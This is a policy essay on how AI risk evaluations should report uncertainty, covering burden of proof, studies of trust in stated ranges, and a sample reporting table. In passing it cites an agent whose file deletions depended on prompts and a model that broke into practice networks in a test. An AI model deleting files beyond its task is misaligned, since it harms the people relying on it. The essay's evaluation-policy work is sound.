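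Most systems need both permanent safeguards and temporary delays. A developer might add a filter permanently and delay only the untested feature. If testing takes too long, a limited release with monitoring may be better than a continued delay, provided the developer could stop any harm in time.

Uncertainty about people's choices needs a different response, since a hold could end before those choices are made. Developers who follow the European code must report the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer apply. For example, a developer could write that its assessment assumes no rival has published the weights of an equally capable model, and commit to reviewing its safeguards within a week if one does.

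### Two ways to abuse the labels

Calling a risk an open question can be a way to put off a decision. A company that opposes a safety rule can argue that the government should wait for more research, and an agency that doesn't want to approve a model can keep asking for one more study. Almost any uncertainty is reducible in principle, so either can justify years of delay just by calling the uncertainty reducible.

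A good test of such claims is to ask for the name of the study, its date, and the result that would end the delay. Somebody could answer all three questions for system B, but nobody could for system A. In 1990, a government that wanted to wait for a narrower estimate of climate sensitivity couldn't have given a reliable date.

A delay also needs a default for when the study is late. If the developer controls access to the model, the delay should continue until the study is finished, because otherwise the developer could end it by stalling the study. If a government agency is running the study, the delay should end on the agreed date unless the agency publishes its reasons for an extension. If the model is already in use, temporary safeguards should apply in the meantime so that nobody gains by waiting.

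The opposite abuse is for a developer to call a risk unavoidable, on the grounds that every complex system fails occasionally and no amount of testing would change that. Even if that is true, the developer still has to add a safeguard when the known risk is over the limit.

The claim that failures are random can also be false, as with the agent whose file deletions turned out to depend mostly on the prompts. Before accepting the claim, a regulator could ask the developer to rerun the failed tasks and look for something they have in common. That takes days, and the developer should have done it anyway.

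Regulators can make both abuses less rewarding by choosing the rule carefully. A mean rule is a good first test because relabeling the uncertainty doesn't change the result, and a system that fails it shouldn't run without better safeguards. If a system passes on the mean but fails on a high percentile, the developer should have to offer a study or close monitoring. A ban would be too strict for most harms, though it could be right for an irreversible one. Developers would still have some reason to label their uncertainty as chance, since that would let them avoid the study, but they would gain much less from avoiding a study than from winning an approval.

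### Who has to prove what

A threshold needs a rule for who bears the burden of proof, because that party loses when the evidence doesn't settle whether a system is over the limit. Suppose the limit is 5 percent for the model that broke into the practice network in 3 of 100 attempts. That result is consistent with true rates on both sides of the limit, so a developer couldn't prove that the rate is below 5 percent, and a regulator couldn't prove that it is above.

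The developer should usually bear the burden of proof on questions that tests can answer. It has the model and the staff, and another 900 attempts would probably settle this case within days. If the regulator bore the burden, the developer would be better off not running those tests.

In nuclear regulation, the power company has to justify its application, and Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff may reject it if the justification is too weak. The European code also asks AI developers to justify in detail why they consider a risk acceptable. California's law on advanced AI models is less demanding, according to Anterola and colleagues, because it penalizes developers who break their own safety frameworks but not those whose frameworks are too weak.

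If nobody can answer a question, putting the whole burden of proof on the developer amounts to a ban. No company can prove that its model will never contribute to a disaster, just as no engineer can prove what will happen to buried waste over 10,000 years. The law on WIPP therefore requires a "reasonable expectation" that the repository will meet the limits, rather than proof, which "is not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word."

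AI regulators could combine the two standards. A developer would have to present test results for everything it could have tested before release, and a reasonable case for the rest. It would also have to explain why it considered each remaining question untestable before release, and independent evaluators with access to the model could check whether a test was possible.

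## How readers respond and what a report should state

A statement about uncertainty is useful only if readers react to it sensibly. Psychologists have tested how people react to reducible and irreducible uncertainty, mostly in studies of students, investors and members of the public.

### Knowable or random

Even young children treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Fox and Ulkumen describe an experiment in which children aged four to six predicted the color of a block from a bag by putting trays under an orange door, a green door or both. If the experimenter hadn't drawn the block yet, so that its color was still a matter of chance, most children hedged by putting a tray under each door. If the experimenter had already drawn it but kept it hidden, most chose a single door, even though they knew no more about its color.

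Adults who expect a pattern keep looking for it, which costs them money if there isn't one. Suppose one button pays out at random 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent. A gambler who always presses the first button wins 70 percent of the time. One who presses it only 70 percent of the time, hoping to work out the sequence, wins 58 percent. Fox and Ulkumen cite a study by Schul and others in which people were more likely to stick with the best option when told that a target had been placed at random than when told that someone with a reason to deceive them had placed it. So describing the source of uncertainty can change what people do, although the second description also warned them about an opponent.

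Fox and others later developed the Epistemic-Aleatory Rating Scale to measure these perceptions. People rate their agreement with ten statements about an event, such as that it "is in principle knowable in advance" or has "an element of randomness". In *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016) gave the scale to 154 students, who also chose between "I am __% sure" and "I think there is a __% chance" for each event. The students chose "sure" more often for events they considered knowable and "chance" more often for events they considered random. However, one extra point on the seven-point scale for knowability raised the choice of "sure" by only about 3 percentage points.

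Ülkümen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 965 statements from the *New York Times*. Words such as "chance" and "likely", rather than "sure" or "confident", appeared in 71 percent of statements about future events and 45 percent of those about past events. In a further experiment, listeners inferred different kinds of reasoning from the two sets of words.

Evaluators could use this everyday distinction without explaining the word "epistemic". They could write that they are "95 percent sure that the success rate is below 20 percent" and that each attempt has "a 12 percent chance of success". The wording won't be enough on its own, because many readers will miss such a small difference.

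Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017) found in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* that people give probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent for events they see as more knowable and less random. An interviewer who tells experts that a question is "reducible" before asking for a probability might therefore push their answers toward the extremes. Asking for the probability first and discussing the label afterwards is probably safer.

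### Seeking advice or spreading bets

Investors already behave in the ways that the labels "reducible" and "irreducible" are supposed to encourage. *Investor Behavior Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* reports that people who see the stock market as more knowable are more likely to ask experts for guidance, and respond more to available information when deciding whether to invest. Those who see it as more random are more likely to spread their money across different investments.

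This is encouraging for labeling, but it doesn't show that either group invests well. An investor who pays an adviser to predict random price movements wastes money, as does a government that pays for a study that can't answer its question. Investors who consider the market knowable may also differ in experience or confidence, which could explain some of the difference in behavior.

How an analyst presents data can change which kind of uncertainty people see. In a dissertation on investors, Talloen (2021) reports that graphs of price levels make uncertainty seem more knowable than graphs of relative price changes do. Similarly, a chart of rising AI test scores might make the next model's score look more predictable than a chart of the score increases between models. But a graph doesn't always affect decisions. In a separate paper, Talloen found that adding price graphs to summary statistics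 did not increase trading or reduce diversification.

Management scholars draw a related distinction between mitigating uncertainty and managing its consequences. In *Mitigating versus Managing Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainty*, Packard and Clark (2020) give the example of an airline worried about oil prices, which can watch events in oil-producing countries to predict the price better, or buy a hedge so that a price rise does less damage. They argue that information can mitigate only epistemic uncertainty. Their argument is theoretical, so it shows what managers should do if the theory is right, not what they actually do.

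Packard and Clark count free choices as aleatory and say that giving Sue a 30 percent chance of going bowling today is a fallacy, because she could do endlessly many other things. That seems too strong, because her friends can make a useful forecast if she has gone bowling on most Fridays for ten years. But Packard and Clark are right that she can change her mind until she acts, and so can a company that has announced a model's release date.

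### Trust in numbers

Evaluators may worry that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some also saw a numerical range, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.5 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. The difference between 4.5 and 4.3 was not statistically significant.

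Across four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number, while the sentence lowered that trust by 0.21. In the fifth experiment, with 1,531 readers of a real BBC News article, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% had no detectable effect on trust in either the figure or the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) describes a growing body of research with similar findings.

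AI developers often use the kind of wording that did worst in these experiments. Phrases such as "could not rule out" and "within the margin of error" indicate that there is uncertainty but not how much. A range would be more informative and would probably reduce readers' trust less.

Readers also need something to compare the range with. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, people's sense of how uncertain the number was did not change significantly. An evaluation that reports a success rate of "2 to 22 percent" should therefore state the developer's limit of 20 percent next to it.

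### When scientists say that nobody can know

The unemployment figures were uncertain because knowledge about the present was incomplete. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions*, tested how people respond to a forecast, and to scientists admitting that some uncertainty is irreducible. They told 1,174 American adults that the sea was predicted to rise by about 4 feet in a century. Some were also told that the rise could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7.

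*Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (Stanford News, 2019) reports that giving both the best and the worst case, rather than only the most likely figure, raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points. Giving only the worst case did not have this benefit. Half of the participants then read that storm surge could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways", which lowered the share with high trust to 4.9 points below its level with the single figure.

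Howe suggests that scientists could emphasize uncertainty with clear bounds and avoid overwhelming the public with factors that nobody can quantify. This would be bad advice for an AI evaluation if it led the evaluators to leave out the most important danger. The experiment also doesn't show that the word "irreducible" lowers trust. The storm surge sentence added a new hazard, a warning that it would make things worse, and a claim that it was unpredictable, and any of these could have caused the drop.

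Officials should trust a model's score less as a guide to real attacks if nobody has tested the model against a defended network. A statement of uncertainty that lowers their trust for this reason has had its intended effect.

### What carries over to officials

The participants in these experiments were not officials reading AI evaluations. An official may have technical staff, can ask the evaluators questions, and has to defend the decision afterwards. The exact effects on trust probably won't be the same for officials, but the advice to give numbers and both ends of a range should still apply, because it takes almost no effort to follow and officials are readers too.

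None of these experiments tested whether telling officials which studies could reduce the uncertainty leads them to order the right one. A trial could randomly give officials different versions of the same evaluation, then ask whether they would release the model, require a safeguard or wait for a particular test. If 30 percent chose the most useful test after reading one version and 60 percent after reading another, about 40 officials per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting an effect on trust as small as 0.15 standard deviations would take about 700 per group, which may be more than anyone could recruit, so researchers should test the effect on decisions first.

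### A sample statement

A useful statement would give the estimate, the quality of its evidence and the main sources of uncertainty. For each source, it would identify a study that could reduce the uncertainty, how long the study would take, what it would cost and what uncertainty would remain afterwards. All numbers in the following example are invented.

The model's estimated success rate is 12 percent, based on 18 break-ins in 150 attempts across 30 practice networks. The 95 percent interval, which allows for some networks being easier than others, is 2 to 22 percent. The developer's limit is 20 percent.

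The evidence is of moderate quality for undefended practice networks but weak for real companies because no test included security staff who could respond to an attack.

*Decision date.* The developer will decide on release in eight weeks.

| Source of uncertainty | What could reduce it | Time and cost | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 30 networks | Test 90 more | 6 weeks, $300,000 | An interval about half as wide |
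| Testers may have missed some of the model's ability | A second team with better tools | 3 weeks, $100,000 | Criminals with more time could still do better |
| No defenders in the tests | A trial with a volunteer company's security staff | 3 months, $500,000 | Differences between companies |
| Luck in each attempt | No study; a safeguard could lower the success rate | 2 weeks to add a filter | Some attempts would still succeed |
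| Whether a rival publishes an equally capable model | No study; review the decision if it happens | One week for a review | The rival's choice, until it acts |

Testing 90 more networks with the present tools has roughly a three in four chance of bringing the whole interval below 20 percent. The developer will change its decision and add the filter before release if the second team's success rate is above 20 percent.

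An official who reads this can see that two of the studies will finish before the decision and one won't. The official might ask for the faster studies and for a limited release until the trial with defenders is done. Readers can also check the forecast of "three in four" later.

The statement uses its second column in place of the words "epistemic" and "aleatory". The column is more useful than those labels because readers who disagree with an entry can point to a cheaper study or explain why the proposed one would fail.

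### Three simpler formats

A bare label such as "98 percent aleatory" could mislead because the percentage depends on the model, as in the file-deletion example. If the evaluators treat every attack as an attempt on a randomly chosen network, only about 2 percent of the variance in whether the next attempt succeeds comes from not knowing the overall success rate, so they could use that label. If they instead count the differences between networks as knowable, about 60 percent of the variance is epistemic. Neither percentage reflects the missing defenders. Readers also might not combine the two kinds of uncertainty as variances. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), which develops a scale for how predictable people find a system, argues that a system's overall predictability is more than the sum of the two parts.

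Even when an uncertainty is labeled correctly, a reader can choose the wrong study to reduce it. Wilson and colleagues reanalyzed tests in which a language model ranked equally qualified job candidates. When they compared white and Black men, 55 percent of the cases counted as discrimination under one common threshold and 21 percent under another. Sampling error was about 1 percentage point either way. The researchers call the choice of threshold an epistemic uncertainty, but a funder who therefore bought more test data would learn nothing about which threshold to use, because what counts as discrimination is partly a question for lawmakers and courts.

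A plain list of uncertainties avoids arguments about labels and takes less work than the full statement. Many developers already publish lists of limitations. For the invented evaluation, the list would be the first column of the table. The official would learn about the missing defenders, which the bare label leaves out, but couldn't tell whether waiting eight weeks would help.

Risk scientists often use a third format, a rating of the "strength of knowledge" behind an estimate. Under criteria Flage and Aven proposed in 2009, assessors rate the knowledge as strong, moderate or weak based on how reasonable their assumptions are, how much reliable data they have, how well they understand the phenomenon and whether experts agree. Wilson and colleagues report some consensus among risk scientists that probabilities with such a rating are more informative and trustworthy than probabilities with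 other kinds of uncertainty judgment.

The rating describes the strength of the knowledge, not the quality of the assessors' work. A careful team with little data should report weak knowledge, and its assessment could still be better than one that uses more data but hides its assumptions. The rating is worth including because without it an honest team may look incompetent. But like the IPCC's confidence scale, it doesn't show whether more research could reduce the uncertainty. The sample statement therefore uses the rating only for the quality of the evidence, and the table covers the rest.

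### The burden on authors

Completing the table would be new work for many evaluators. Wilson and colleagues examined 22 hiring studies and found no formal treatment of epistemic uncertainty in any of them. They propose an "AI Risk Report Card" to standardize reporting, but say researchers still need to test whether it is useful.

Evaluators can reduce the work by listing only uncertainties that could change the decision. They could also reuse much of the table from one model to the next, though they might then copy old entries without checking them. Requiring a date and an expected result for each study would make such copying easier to catch.

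If a report has to name a study for every uncertainty, its authors may invent studies that sound useful. The National Academies warn that pressure to reduce uncertainties "may lead to catastrophic misinformation". The format should therefore accept "no known study" as an answer. An uncertainty with that answer may still be reducible. Packard and Clark point out that ancient sky-watchers couldn't predict eclipses, and no one at the time could have said what it would take to learn how.

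### Whether two assessors would agree

In Fox and Ulkumen's framework, different people can see the same event as more or less random, and one person's view can change between occasions. Two assessors would therefore probably disagree about many bare labels. In the newspaper study, two judges who didn't know the hypothesis classified the statements by features such as timing and the speaker's control over the event. They agreed on 78 percent of their initial classifications and settled the rest by discussion.

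That is tolerable for research on newspapers but would be poor for a two-way label that could delay a product. Two assessors who each called 80 percent of uncertainties "reducible" at random would agree 68 percent of the time.

Assessors might agree more about the entries in the table than about whether an uncertainty is epistemic, because the entries answer narrower questions, such as whether a second team could finish in three weeks. Evaluators could check this by giving two teams the same test results and asking each to write a statement without seeing the other's. Agreement on the exact costs would matter less than agreement on which studies could finish before the decision and which results would change it. If the teams disagreed on either point, the official should see both statements, especially when one team works for the developer.
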